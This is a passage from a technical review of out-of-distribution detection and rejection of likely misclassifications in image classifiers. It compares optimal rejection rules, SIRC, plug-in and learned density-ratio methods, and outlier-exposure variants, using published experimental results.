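| Class risk + c/r, with the best c | 13.3% | 0.88 |

The density ratio is the best detector of outliers, but of the three scores that can meet the limits, it leaves the most errors.

A similar result holds when there are no outliers. Paplhám and colleagues look for the system that accepts the most inputs while keeping the average loss and average regret on accepted inputs within limits. That system scores each input by (1 − w) · (loss of the best possible predictor) + w · (regret), for some w between ½ and 1, so regret takes the place of the outlier term. The system ranks inputs by their total expected loss at w = ½ and by regret alone at w = 1.

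### Costs that make s2 or s3 optimal

The rule of Narasimhan and colleagues assigns no cost to rejecting an outlier. The cost-based model of Franc and colleagues allows such a cost, and certain choices of it make s2 or s3 optimal.

Suppose that every wrong acceptance costs 1, whether the input is a misclassified inlier or an outlier, and that every rejection costs d. A prediction on x is right with probability g(x) · m(x), which is s2(x). Accepting x therefore has an expected cost of 1 − s2(x), and the best rule is to reject when

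1 − s2(x) > d.

This is Chow's rule extended to outliers, on which every prediction is wrong.

If accepting an outlier costs 1 − 1/K instead, the expected cost of accepting x is

g(x) · (1 − m(x)) + (1 − g(x)) · (1 − 1/K) = 1 − s3(x),

so the best rule is to reject when 1 − s3(x) > d. The discount of 1/K is the expected accuracy on outliers with random labels. With 1,000 classes the discount hardly matters, but with two classes an accepted outlier costs only half as much as a misclassified inlier. Few applications would have a reason to make outliers cheaper when there are fewer known classes. The discount comes from the uniform labels, and an engineer who uses s3 adopts it without choosing it.

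Both rules also draw lines in the plane. Since (1 − g)/g = λ/r, dividing the costs by g turns the rule for s2 into

(1 − m(x)) + (1 − d) · λ/r(x) > d.

Accepting an outlier costs 1 and rejecting it costs d, so rejecting it reduces the cost by 1 − d. Therefore c is (1 − d) · λ, which falls as d rises. For s3, c is (1 − 1/K − d) · λ.

This is why s2 can make the right decision at every d even though its ranking matches no single value of c. Take λ = 1 and d = 0.3, so that c = 0.7. The totals for A to D are then 0.13, 0.78, 1.64 and 1.20, which rank C last, while s2 ranks it second. But both rules accept only A, whose total is below 0.3 and whose s2 is above 0.7. If d rises to 0.72, c falls to 0.28, and both rules accept A and C. As the threshold changes, a fixed c gives parallel lines, whereas the lines for s2 all pass through the point with class risk 1 and ratio −1/λ, which no input can reach.

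The right ranking therefore depends on what the engineer limits. If the engineer limits the share of inliers rejected, and the other two errors have fixed weights, the best ranking uses a fixed c. If the engineer limits the share of all inputs rejected, and all wrong acceptances are equally bad, the best ranking is s2. Under this second limit, c still varies with the threshold when accepted outliers count for more than misclassified inliers. In the main experiments of Narasimhan and colleagues, inliers and outliers are equally common and an accepted outlier counts three times as much as a misclassified inlier, so their optimal rule has c = 3 − t.

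Heng and Soh's likelihood ratio treats all errors alike, so it needs no second score. If every prediction on an outlier counts as wrong, the density of correctly classified inputs is proportional to p(x) · s2(x) and the density of misclassified inputs is proportional to p(x) · (1 − s2(x)), where p is the mixture density. The ratio of the first to the second increases with s2, so it ranks inputs in the same order as s2.

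### A heuristic that multiplies two scores

Before these rules were known, Xia and Bouganis proposed a heuristic called Softmax Information Retaining Combination, or SIRC. It starts from a score that is good at finding misclassified inliers, such as the largest softmax probability m̂(x). It then adds a second score S(x), which contains little information about the class but tends to be lower for outliers. They tried two such scores, both computed from the network's internal features. One is the L1 norm, the sum of the features' absolute values. The other is the residual score, which falls as the features move away from the subspace where most of the variation among inliers lies. SIRC rejects x when

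(1 − m̂(x)) · (1 + exp(−b · (S(x) − a)))

is too large. By default, a is three standard deviations below the mean of S among inliers, and b is one divided by the standard deviation.

The second factor is 1.05 at the inlier mean of S, 2 at three standard deviations below the mean, and 21 at six. Among typical inliers, SIRC therefore ranks inputs almost exactly as the softmax probability does, and S matters only when it is unusually low. Xia and Bouganis preferred this to a weighted sum because, in their experiments, catching more outliers with the sum's straight boundary meant losing much of the separation between correct and incorrect predictions.

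Their argument applies to sums that include a score such as the L1 norm, which varies among ordinary inliers. By contrast, if outliers are mostly unlike the inliers, the ratio 1/r is close to zero for typical inliers and very large for clear outliers, so adding c/r barely changes the ranking among typical inliers.

Narasimhan and colleagues and Franc and colleagues point out that SIRC is generally suboptimal even with perfect inputs, because the optimal rule adds the two terms instead of multiplying them. The difference is clearest when the classifier is certain, which makes the first factor zero. The product is then zero for any finite S(x), and SIRC accepts the input at any positive threshold. If the classifier is certain that a dog is a truck, the dog gets the best possible score, however unfamiliar its features are. The optimal rule instead rejects every input with 1/r above t/c, where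 its boundary line meets the vertical axis, even if the input's class risk is zero.

### Plugging estimates into the optimal rule

A plug-in rule replaces m and r in the optimal formula with estimates. Narasimhan and colleagues bound how far the resulting joint cost can exceed its minimum. The bound uses two errors, each averaged over an equal mixture of inliers and outliers. The first is the error in the class probabilities, summed over classes, and the second is the error in the inlier posterior g for λ = 1. The excess is at most four times the sum of the two averages, so if both are 0.01, it is at most 0.08.

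They tested two kinds of plug-in rule. One needs no outliers in training and uses the same scores as SIRC, but treats the L1 norm or the residual score as if it were the density ratio. The other learns the ratio from inliers and an unlabelled mixture, as described earlier. Their metric averages the joint risk of the accepted inputs over all rejection rates, and lower values are better. These are the results for a pretrained ImageNet classifier with no training outliers:

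| Test outliers | Softmax | SIRC, residual | Plug-in, residual | Plug-in, L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 0.227 | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.261 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.234 | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.257 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.145 | 0.337 |
| Colorectal (tissue) | 0.218 | 0.161 | 0.149 | 0.283 |
| iNaturalist | 0.195 | 0.175 | 0.162 | 0.219 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.252 | 0.270 |
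| OpenImages-O | 0.203 | 0.201 | 0.215 | 0.222 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.378 | 0.333 |

With the residual score, the plug-in rule did better than SIRC on five of the eight outlier sets, but on the other three, including textures, it did worse than even the softmax probability alone. With the L1 norm, it did worse than the softmax probability on all eight.

These losses are consistent with the theory, because neither score is a density ratio. Doubling a score leaves its AUROC unchanged, but in the plug-in rule it halves the term for outliers, just as halving c would. SIRC avoids this problem because it sets a and b from the score's mean and standard deviation. In an earlier preprint, Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge that their plug-in rules often do worse than SIRC when the ratio is poorly estimated.

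In the preprint, the residual plug-in also did much worse than SIRC on textures for a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, with a joint risk of 0.461 against 0.355. The published version revised these figures to 0.264 and 0.311, so the plug-in now has the lower risk. On SVHN, the plug-in did better than SIRC in both versions. In the preprint, its advantage there grew from 0.017 to 0.101 as the penalty for accepting an outlier rose from one to nine times the penalty for misclassifying an inlier.

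The CIFAR-100 experiments also show what happens when the training outliers differ from the test outliers. In the table, the first two methods use no training outliers. The last three columns are for the learned plug-in rule, with training outliers from the same set as the test outliers, from a set of 300,000 random images, or from OpenImages:

| Test outliers | SIRC, residual | Plug-in, residual | Learned, same set | Learned, random images | Learned, OpenImages |
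|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.258 | 0.205 | 0.221 | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| Places | 0.333 | 0.324 | 0.199 | 0.305 | 0.182 |
| LSUN | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.209 | 0.243 | 0.267 |
| LSUN, resized | 0.383 | 0.321 | 0.215 | 0.187 | 0.186 |
| Textures | 0.311 | 0.264 | 0.218 | 0.249 | 0.292 |

On SVHN, learning from OpenImages gave a joint risk of 0.315, slightly worse than the 0.307 from the softmax probability alone. Narasimhan and colleagues attribute such results to poor estimates of the ratio for unfamiliar outliers. On Places and the resized LSUN images, however, OpenImages worked better than outliers from the test set's own source. This may be because outliers made up 90% of the mixture in the experiments with OpenImages and random images, but only 10% in those with matching outliers. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the type of outlier from that of the number available.

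### Learning the ratio with a capped output

Franc and colleagues prove that no algorithm that learns from inliers alone is guaranteed to get close to the optimal joint rule for every pair of distributions. Their method, POSCOD, therefore also uses an unlabelled mixture. It trains an ordinary classifier to estimate the class risk, then uses that classifier's features to estimate the probability that an input comes from the labelled inliers rather than the mixture.

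This probability has an upper limit below 1, because the mixture contains inliers too. If the two samples are the same size and half of the mixture consists of outliers, even an input that could only be an inlier has a probability of 2/3. Ordinary logistic regression on fixed features has no such limit, since its output can approach 1. POSCOD uses

1/(1 + |a| + exp(v(x))),

where v(x) is a linear function of the features, and learns a along with the weights. In the example, a is 0.5, which gives the limit of 2/3. The model is exact when the features of inliers and outliers follow Gaussians with the same covariance. The value of a also reveals the share of outliers in the mixture, provided that the outlier distribution does not itself contain a share of inliers.

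They tested POSCOD on ImageNet with half of the unlabelled mixture made up of outliers. Their metric is the area under the curve of the joint objective over all values of T, with α = 0.5, in per cent. Lower is better:

| Test outliers | Softmax | Estimated ratio | SIRC | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 17.47 | 14.25 | 14.27 | 6.37 |
| NINCO | 13.59 | 16.67 | 12.67 | 7.44 |
| iNaturalist | 9.35 | 12.70 | 8.02 | 4.16 |
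| Textures | 12.15 | 13.19 | 10.50 | 4.38 |
| OpenImage-O | 11.05 | 15.65 | 9.75 | 6.48 |

SIRC and the linear rule use the same two estimates, so the gap between them comes from how they combine the estimates. The linear rule has less than half the area of either score alone in most rows. But the training outliers came from the same collections as the test outliers, which favours any method that learns the ratio.

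Much of SIRC's deficit comes from its default parameters. In a separate test, Franc and colleagues estimated the ratio from clean outliers and tuned both rules on the test data. On SSB-hard, tuning lowered SIRC from 13.24 to 6.59, but the linear rule only from 6.10 to 5.88. On NINCO, tuned SIRC was slightly ahead, at 6.61 to the linear rule's 6.67. These tuned results are not achievable in practice, but they suggest that the product form can come close to the optimal line if its parameters suit the scores.

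The linear rule also loses some of its advantage when the ratio is less accurate. When ordinary logistic regression replaced the capped model, SIRC did better on iNaturalist (4.34 compared with 5.15), and the two rules tied on OpenImage-O. When both rules used existing detector scores that require no outliers, the best version of SIRC beat the best linear combination on SSB-hard and NINCO but lost on the other three sets.

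In their 2023 experiments, Franc and colleagues had already combined such scores, adding a nearest-neighbour distance to the softmax score. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, they required the system to accept at least 80% of inliers and at most 21% of outliers. The error rate on accepted inliers was 0.676% with the softmax score, 0.665% with the distance and 0.652% with both. Part of this small gain arises because the metric uses the weight that works best on the evaluation data.

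## Why trained detectors perform alike

Outlier exposure, an extra class and an in-versus-out discriminator detect outliers about equally well when trained with the same network, outliers and schedule. Early studies reached different conclusions about which objective was best, but each compared methods under its own conditions. A controlled comparison finds that no method is consistently best, and shows that a shared optimum only partly explains their similar performance.

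### A comparison that changes only the objective

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the same 40-layer network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs (passes through the inliers), with OpenImages photographs as the training outliers. Every method except energy training used the same batch sizes, image augmentation and learning-rate schedule, with λ = 1. Energy training instead fine-tuned the already trained plain classifier for ten epochs. They also trained a "joint" network, whose K class outputs and separate discriminator output share the same features.

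The table gives the mean FPR95, in per cent, over seven sets of test outliers for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100. No method was trained on any of these sets. The last column averages five settings: these two, the same two with Tiny Images as the training outliers, and a nine-class animal subset of ImageNet with the other ImageNet classes as outliers.

| Method | Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Five settings |
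|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | Largest probability | 53.0 | 67.6 | 60.8 |
| Outlier exposure | s3 | 15.2 | 35.0 | 19.5 |
| Extra class | s1 | 18.8 | 31.1 | 19.3 |
| Extra class | s2 | 16.5 | 33.3 | 19.6 |
| Joint network | s1 | 19.6 | 31.9 | 18.9 |
| Joint network | s2 | 16.0 | 33.0 | 18.4 |
| Energy | Negative energy | 18.6 | 35.9 | – |

On CIFAR-10, training on outliers lowers FPR95 by more than 33 points, while the choice of objective and score changes it by at most 4.4. Scores that include class confidence do better there, but on CIFAR-100 the order reverses and s1 does best. Over the five settings, the outlier-trained methods are within 1.3 points of each other.

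These averages make the methods look somewhat more alike than they are. Three of the seven CIFAR-10 test sets are so easy that nearly every outlier-trained method has an FPR95 close to zero on them, and on the harder sets the advantages of s1 and s2 partly cancel out.

Energy has no five-setting average because Bitterwolf and colleagues did not test it on the ImageNet subset. Over the four CIFAR settings it averages 24.1%, compared with 22.3% to 23.3% for the other outlier-trained methods. It also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.2% to 73.5%, while the other methods stayed within half a percentage point of the plain classifier. The energy penalty does not conflict with classification at its optimum, so the drop in accuracy must come from the fine-tuning.

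### Which differences are larger than chance

Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated the OpenImages experiments with five random seeds. These are the means and standard deviations of the average FPR95:

| Method | Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | s3 | 15.5 ± 0.3 | 35.2 ± 0.8 |
| Extra class | s1 | 19.2 ± 0.3 | 31.1 ± 0.4 |
| Extra class | s2 | 16.0 ± 0.6 | 35.5 ± 2.1 |
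| Joint network | s1 | 20.5 ± 0.5 | 32.2 ± 0.2 |
| Joint network | s2 | 16.3 ± 0.4 | 33.1 ± 0.6 |

For the extra class, s2 is 3.2 points better than s1 on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 points worse on CIFAR-100. Each gap is more than four times its standard error, so neither is likely to be noise.

Outlier exposure and the extra class with s2 differ by about half a point on each dataset, which could easily be chance. On CIFAR-100, the extra class was 1.7 points ahead in the single runs but is slightly behind over five runs, so the single-run result could have been mistaken for an improvement.

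Some small differences are probably real too. Outlier exposure scores 0.8 points higher than the joint network with s2 on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 points lower on CIFAR-100. Both gaps exceed three standard errors. With s1, the extra class scores about one point higher than the joint network on both datasets. These two methods have the same optimum, so the difference must come from how well each network estimates g(x) or extrapolates it to unfamiliar images.

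The standard deviations measure only the randomness of training. A different choice of test sets could change the averages by much more.

### Why the scores mostly agree

The formulas for s2 and s3 differ, but for the same network their average FPR95 never differed by more than about 0.1 points over the five seeds. To see why, suppose that s2 ranks input a above input b. Then s3 reverses the order only if

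s2(a) − s2(b) < (g(a) − g(b))/K.

If the inlier posteriors of two inputs differ by 0.6, their ranking can reverse only if their product scores are within 0.06 of each other with ten classes, or within 0.006 with a hundred. Few pairs are this close, and a reversal changes FPR95 only if it moves an outlier across the threshold.

The posterior score s1 can differ more, but only where the class is uncertain. If m(x) is 1, s1 and s2 both equal g(x), and s3 equals g(x) · (1 − 1/K) + 1/K, so all three rank these inputs in the same order. An ideal classifier's accuracy equals the average of m over inliers. The CIFAR-10 networks are about 95% accurate, which suggests that most inliers have class confidence near 1. On CIFAR-100, accuracy is only 77%, so many inliers must be ambiguous.

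Ambiguous inliers can raise the FPR95 of s2 sharply. Suppose 10% of inliers have g = 0.99 and m = 0.5, so their s2 is 0.495. To accept 95% of inliers, a detector using s2 must set its threshold at or below 0.495, so it accepts an outlier with g = 0.6 and m = 0.9, whose s2 is 0.54. A detector using s1 could set its threshold near 0.99 and reject that outlier.

This may explain part of the reversal on CIFAR-100. AUROC depends less on the lowest-scoring inliers, and there is no reversal by that metric. Over five runs of the extra-class model on CIFAR-100, s1 averaged an AUROC of 0.885 and s2 averaged 0.902.

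### What shared features contribute

The joint network can help separate the effect of an objective's optimum from the effect of training on outliers. Its class outputs are trained only on labelled inliers, with ordinary cross-entropy, and the outlier loss is applied to a different output. At the optimum, the class outputs therefore match a plain classifier's wherever inliers can occur.

In practice, the joint network's class outputs detect outliers much better than the plain classifier's. Using only the largest class probability, the joint network had an average FPR95 of 34.9% over the five settings, compared with 60.8% for the plain classifier. The best method improved on the plain classifier by 42 points, so this 26-point improvement is most of that gain, and it must come from features that the class outputs share with the discriminator. But the benefit is erratic. On CIFAR-100 with OpenImages,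 FPR95 averaged 56.5% with a standard deviation of 6.9 points, and one run was no better than the plain classifier.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained the discriminator and the classifier as separate networks, then combined their outputs:

| Discriminator | Classifier | Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Not used | s1 | 23.5 | 32.5 |
| Separate | Plain | s3 | 21.4 | 41.9 |
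| Joint | Not used | s1 | 19.6 | 31.9 |
| Joint | Joint | s3 | 16.1 | 33.1 |
| Joint | Plain | s3 | 16.0 | 33.4 |

Joint training lowers FPR95 for s3 by 5.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.9 on CIFAR-100. Nearly all of this improvement comes from a better discriminator, since combining the joint discriminator with the plain classifier works almost as well as the whole joint network.

In the CIFAR-100 column, the two discriminators are almost equally good on their own, yet differ by more than eight points when combined with the same plain classifier. One possible explanation is that s1 depends only on the order of the posterior estimates, while s3 also depends on their values. Suppose that both discriminators give inliers 0.999, but the first gives an outlier 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1. Both rank the outlier below the inliers. But if the classifier gives the outlier a confidence of 0.9, its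 s3 with a hundred classes is 0.81 with the first discriminator and 0.10 with the second. An ambiguous inlier with a confidence of 0.5 has an s3 of about 0.5, so the outlier scores below that inlier only with the second discriminator.

### How much the theorems explain

The theorems apply most directly to new images from the training outlier distribution, where s1 should be best. On held-out OpenImages photographs, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution, the extra-class model had an FPR95 of 0.05% with s1, 1.09% with s2 and 1.16% with s3. The scores ranked in the same order for the joint network. Outlier exposure, which also uses s3, had an FPR95 of 2.75%, so it estimated that score less accurately.

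The theorems explain why methods that use the same score tend to perform alike on other test outliers. On CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 is 19% to 20% for methods using s1 and 15% to 16% for those using s2 or s3. But a common optimum does not guarantee similar results on images unlike anything in training. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared a discriminator trained against uniform noise with PixelCNN++, a generative model whose density would ideally rank images in the same order. Both separated CIFAR-10 from uniform noise perfectly. Against house numbers, the discriminator had an AUROC of 0.71 and the generative model 0.07. Against photographs of classrooms, the figures were 0.35 and 0.89.

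Uniform noise almost never resembles a photograph, so training against it barely constrains either model's outputs on real images. Training against OpenImages constrains them on a much wider range of photographs, and networks with the same architecture probably extrapolate from those photographs in similar ways.

The choice of training outliers also has a larger effect than the choice of objective. With Tiny Images in place of OpenImages, FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 8.3% for outlier exposure and between 7.4% and 7.6% for the extra class and the joint network, whichever of the three scores they used. The gap between s1 and s2 disappeared. The CIFAR images were originally selected from Tiny Images, which makes it an unusually good match. (The comparison between the two outlier sets is not fully controlled, because the Tiny Images experiments used simpler augmentation and the published networks for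 outlier exposure and the plain classifier.)

Shared data can also make all the methods fail. Bitterwolf and colleagues report that if inliers and outliers are shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels by different interpolation methods, the networks learn to recognise the interpolation. The discriminator then reaches 100% training accuracy, and outlier exposure and the extra class reach almost zero outlier loss, but none of the three generalises to the test outliers.

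### From excess loss to posterior error

The theorems describe exact optima, which no trained network reaches. The earlier bound by Narasimhan and colleagues on a discriminator's average error helps us judge how alike two imperfect networks must be. This bound follows from an inequality for a single input.

If the true posterior at x is g and the discriminator predicts q, its expected loss exceeds the minimum by

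D = g · log(g/q) + (1 − g) · log((1 − g)/(1 − q)).

This excess, D, is at least 2(g − q)², a case of Pinsker's inequality. Both expressions are zero at q = g. The derivative of D with respect to q is (q − g)/(q(1 − q)), and that of 2(g − q)² is 4(q − g). Since q(1 − q) is at most ¼, D grows at least as fast as 2(g − q)² as q moves away from g.

Let δ be the average of D over an equal mixture of inliers and training outliers. The average of (g − q)² is then at most δ/2. An average absolute error never exceeds the square root of the average squared error, so

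average of |g − q| ≤ √(δ/2).

The training objective adds the mean losses on inliers and outliers instead of averaging them, so its excess is 2δ.

The bound is nearly exact for uncertain inputs. Predicting 0.6 when g is 0.5 raises the expected loss by 0.0204 nats (units of natural logarithm), close to the minimum of 0.02 for an error of that size. Predicting 0.89 when g is 0.99 raises it by 0.081 nats, about four times as much.

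A discriminator whose loss is within 0.02 nats of the minimum has an average error of at most 0.1, so two such discriminators differ by at most 0.2 on average. Similarly, Pinsker's inequality for K classes implies that the largest output of a classifier trained with outlier exposure is within √(δ/2) of s3 on average, where δ is now the excess of the outlier-exposure loss over its minimum. So if two methods have the same ideal score and both come close to their minimum loss, they must give similar scores to most inputs from the training mixture.

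Even so, the bound does not guarantee a similar FPR95. An average squared error of 0.01 allows errors of 0.5 or more on up to 4% of the mixture. If all of these inputs are inliers, they make up 8% of the inliers, which is enough to determine the threshold that accepts 95%. The bound also does not usefully limit errors on images the training mixture almost never produces, such as house numbers when the outliers are ordinary photographs. Nobody knows the minimum possible loss on photographs, so an engineer cannot measure δ for a real network.

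### The outlier weight

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained three of the methods with five values of λ and scored them all with s3. These are the average FPR95 values from single runs:

| λ | Outlier exposure, CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure, CIFAR-100 | Extra class, CIFAR-100 | Joint network, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.3 | 52.4 | 41.2 | 58.5 |
| 0.25 | 16.2 | 46.4 | 42.1 | 41.3 |
| 0.5 | 16.0 | 36.4 | 36.1 | 49.6 |
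| 1 | 15.2 | 35.0 | 33.4 | 33.1 |
| 2 | 16.0 | 33.3 | 32.6 | 34.1 |

λ makes little difference on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 lowering it from 1 to 0.1 raises FPR95 by 8 to 25 points. The three methods differ there by only two points at λ = 1, so a comparison that tunes λ for one method but not another can make the tuned method look better only because of the tuning.

The theory predicts some deterioration as λ falls, because s3 approaches the class confidence, and the plain classifier's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 is 67.6%. A small λ also weakens the training signal from outliers, which could make the estimates worse. The experiment can't separate these effects because it scores each network with the posterior for its own λ. Converting the posteriors of the extra-class and joint networks to a common λ before computing s3 would leave only differences in estimation.

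### When few inliers have labels

The methods stop performing alike when class labels are scarce. Bitterwolf and colleagues kept the labels of every tenth CIFAR image and marked the rest only as inliers. The joint network's discriminator could learn from all 50,000 inliers, while outlier exposure and the joint network's class outputs used only the 5,000 with labels. With OpenImages as the training outliers, the results were:

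| | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure, s3 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 38.1 | 80.4 |
| Joint network, s1 | 86.7 | 28.4 | 51.7 | 54.9 |
| Joint network, s2 | 86.7 | 29.7 | 51.7 | 70.8 |

Random scores would have an FPR95 of 95%, so outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 was not much better than guessing. It accepted 76% of held-out OpenImages photographs, compared with 3% for the discriminator, so unfamiliar test outliers cannot be the only cause of its failure. The network made a thousand passes over the same 5,000 inliers and may have memorised them, which would lower its scores for new inliers.

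Much of the discriminator's advantage comes from training on ten times as many inliers, so the experiment does not show that its loss is better for a given amount of data. The advantage still matters in practice, because the uniform-label loss needs a class label for every inlier and so cannot use unlabelled ones. Unlabelled inliers also helped classification. The joint network's class outputs were 14 points more accurate than outlier exposure's on both datasets, although they were trained on the same 5,000 labels.

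The results also support the explanation based on class confidence. Multiplying the posterior by the class confidence changes FPR95 by about one point when accuracy is 87%, but raises it by 16 points when accuracy is 52%.

### Later comparisons

Narasimhan and colleagues provide a partial replication in the preprint of their work on rejecting both outliers and likely mistakes. They trained a different network on CIFAR-100, using 300,000 random images as most of the training outliers. Averaged over five test sets, the joint risk was 0.265 for an extra class, 0.267 for a discriminator trained with the classifier and 0.268 for outlier exposure, compared with 0.344 for the plain softmax score.

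In another experiment, 90% of the supposed training outliers were unlabelled inliers, and the rest came from the same source as the test outliers. The averages over seven test sets were 0.236, 0.231 and 0.249, in the same order. Outlier exposure may have fallen further behind because inliers in the outlier sample compress the range of g, which changes the ranking by s3 but not by s1.

*AOE* compares methods under OpenOOD, a benchmark with a standard training protocol and fixed datasets. Its tests include ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, with the other 800 ImageNet classes in its main 1,000-class set as training outliers. FPR95 was as follows:

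| Inliers | Test outliers | Plain classifier | Outlier exposure | Extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 48.2 | 19.8 | 22.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 31.7 | 13.1 | 14.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 54.8 | 30.7 | 30.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 58.7 | 54.8 | 51.1 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 54.8 | 52.6 | 51.6 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 35.4 | 35.2 | 34.3 |

Outlier exposure is better on CIFAR-10, and the extra class is slightly better elsewhere. On ImageNet-200 the two perform alike partly because neither improves much on the plain classifier.

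The softened targets of *AOE* change the optimum as well as its estimation. Its gains over outlier exposure are more credible than most because the comparison uses the same data and network. But they are smaller than the abstract suggests, since for each of the six rows the abstract gives the improvement of whichever of the method's two versions did better. The paper identifies the weight on the outlier loss as its most influential setting and gets its best results by raising that weight gradually during training. A strict test of the softened targets would use the same schedule for ordinary outlier exposure.

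In Shah's apple-leaf experiments, the objectives appear to differ greatly. All three outlier-trained methods used the same 1,600 photographs as training outliers:

| Method | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy training | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Extra class | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

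Outlier exposure and energy training use the same photographs as the extra class, also labelled as outliers, so the extra class has no additional information. Its score and the negative energy also have the same ideal ranking. Shah nevertheless treats the extra class as an upper bound because it needs labelled outliers.

The gap between them must therefore come from differences in training. The extra-class network started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, while the other two fine-tuned the finished leaf classifier at a lower learning rate. The extra-class network also used a separate yes-or-no loss for each class instead of softmax. That change alone, without any outliers, raised the plain classifier's AUROC to 0.751 on cars and 0.794 on flowers. Shah also tuned each method separately with a small search. The experiment is therefore useful evidence about these training recipes, but not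 about the objectives.

It also shows that outlier training can be unstable on a small dataset. Outlier exposure did not converge reliably when trained from scratch on about 10,000 images, and a high learning rate combined with a large outlier weight made the network predict nearly uniform probabilities for inliers too.

The largest recent gains come from Shen and colleagues, who score an input by how much better the inlier subspace reconstructs its features than the outlier subspace does. They report an FPR95 of 4.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 13.8% for outlier exposure, and 36.3% on ImageNet, compared with 61.9%. Their CIFAR-10 results for outlier exposure and most other baselines come from an earlier paper whose settings they followed. They ran all but one of the ImageNet baselines themselves.

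Their method does change the target, but not in a direction that the theory favours. Let E_in and E_out be the reconstruction errors in the two subspaces. The loss rewards a small error in the matching subspace and an error of at least h in the other one. With equal weights on inliers and outliers, the expected loss at x is

g · [E_in + max(0, h − E_out)] + (1 − g) · [E_out + max(0, h − E_in)].

If the network could set both errors freely, the best values would be E_in = 0 and E_out = h when g > ½, and E_in = h and E_out = 0 when g < ½. The ideal score, E_out − E_in, therefore takes only the values h and −h, like the output of a discriminator trained with the ordinary hinge loss. This score discards most of the ranking by r, so the improvement must come from estimation and generalisation.

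One of their experiments suggests that much of the improvement over outlier exposure comes from the pretrained features. When they froze the pretrained ImageNet network and learned only the two subspaces, FPR95 was 46.8%, already 15 points below outlier exposure. A feature-based detector that used no outliers reached 49.5%. The existing features thus contain information about novelty that outlier exposure's class probabilities do not capture. Training the whole network lowered FPR95 by another ten points, but it also raised classification accuracy from 68.7% to 75.7%, so some of that reduction may come from a better classifier.

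The advantage also depends on the metric and the training outliers. With 100 ImageNet classes as inliers and 800 others as training outliers, their method improved FPR95 from 69.2% to 63.6% but worsened AUROC from 0.858 to 0.808.

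## When test outliers differ from the training outliers

The optimum of a training objective determines a detector's output only on inputs that the training data could contain. If a test outlier falls outside that set, one detector can flag it while another with the same optimum accepts it.

### Two intervals with a gap between them

Suppose inliers are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and training outliers are uniform on the interval from 3 to 4. The inlier posterior g(x) is 1 on the first interval and 0 on the second. At x = 2 both densities are zero, so the formula for g gives 0/0, which is undefined.

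Any discriminator that outputs 1 on the first interval and 0 on the second has the lowest possible loss, whatever it outputs in between. One such discriminator might switch from 1 to 0 at x = 1.5 and another at x = 2.5. If all test outliers fall between 1.6 and 2.4, the first discriminator has an AUROC of 1. The second gives every outlier the same score as the inliers, so its AUROC is 0.5.

A real model's scores in the gap depend on its inductive bias, the preferences built into its architecture and training procedure. Logistic regression with λ = 1 puts its boundary at x = 2, by symmetry, and its score falls steadily from left to right, so it ranks outliers in the gap below all inliers. But it also gives x = −2 a higher score than any inlier. Its AUROC against outliers there is therefore 0, and more samples from the same two intervals would not correct this.

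Class confidence is also undefined at x = 2, because it is conditional on x being an inlier and no inliers occur there. The product score s2 and the uniform-label score s3 are therefore undefined at that point too, and a network's confidence there is another extrapolation.

Training outliers that cover the whole input domain, as Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend, give g a value everywhere. Suppose one training outlier in a million comes from a uniform distribution between −10 and 10. Within that range, g is now 0 everywhere outside the inlier interval and almost 1 inside it, so the ideal discriminator rejects both x = 2 and x = −2. But a sample of a million outliers contains on average only one point from the uniform distribution and has about a 10% chance of containing any point in the gap, so a trained discriminator would still have little or no data to determine its output there.

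An experiment by Hölle and colleagues has the same feature. They trained a small network on a million samples, with inliers from N(−0.4, 1) and outliers from N(0.4, 1). Both densities are positive everywhere, but the sample has at most about a 1% chance of containing a value above 6. An ordinary discriminator still made confident predictions that far out, which Hölle and colleagues call overconfident extrapolation. The exact posterior is confident there too, with a 99.2% probability that an input at x = 6 is an outlier, so the network extrapolated in the right direction, although the training data could not have confirmed this.

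Their alternative network, which outputs an amount of evidence for each answer, makes less confident predictions in such regions. On driving scenes, this helped most when the test obstacles were unlike the objects pasted into the training images. On a test set of real obstacles such as boxes and pallets, the ordinary discriminator wrongly flagged 6.6% of normal pixels when set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels, while the alternative flagged 1.2%. Across five test sets, the average share of normal pixels wrongly flagged fell from 4.4% to 2.5%.

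### Training against noise

Uniform noise can produce any possible image, but it almost never produces anything like a photograph. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, each from 0 to 255. The probability that every value in a random image falls within 10 of the corresponding value in a given photograph is at most (21/256)^3072, or about 10^(−3336).

In practice, Bitterwolf and colleagues' noise discriminator detected uniform noise perfectly but had an average AUROC of only 0.459 over seven other sets of outliers. It did worse than guessing on every one of those seven except house numbers. PixelCNN++, which has the same ideal ranking, averaged 0.571, and a variational autoencoder, another generative model, averaged 0.580.

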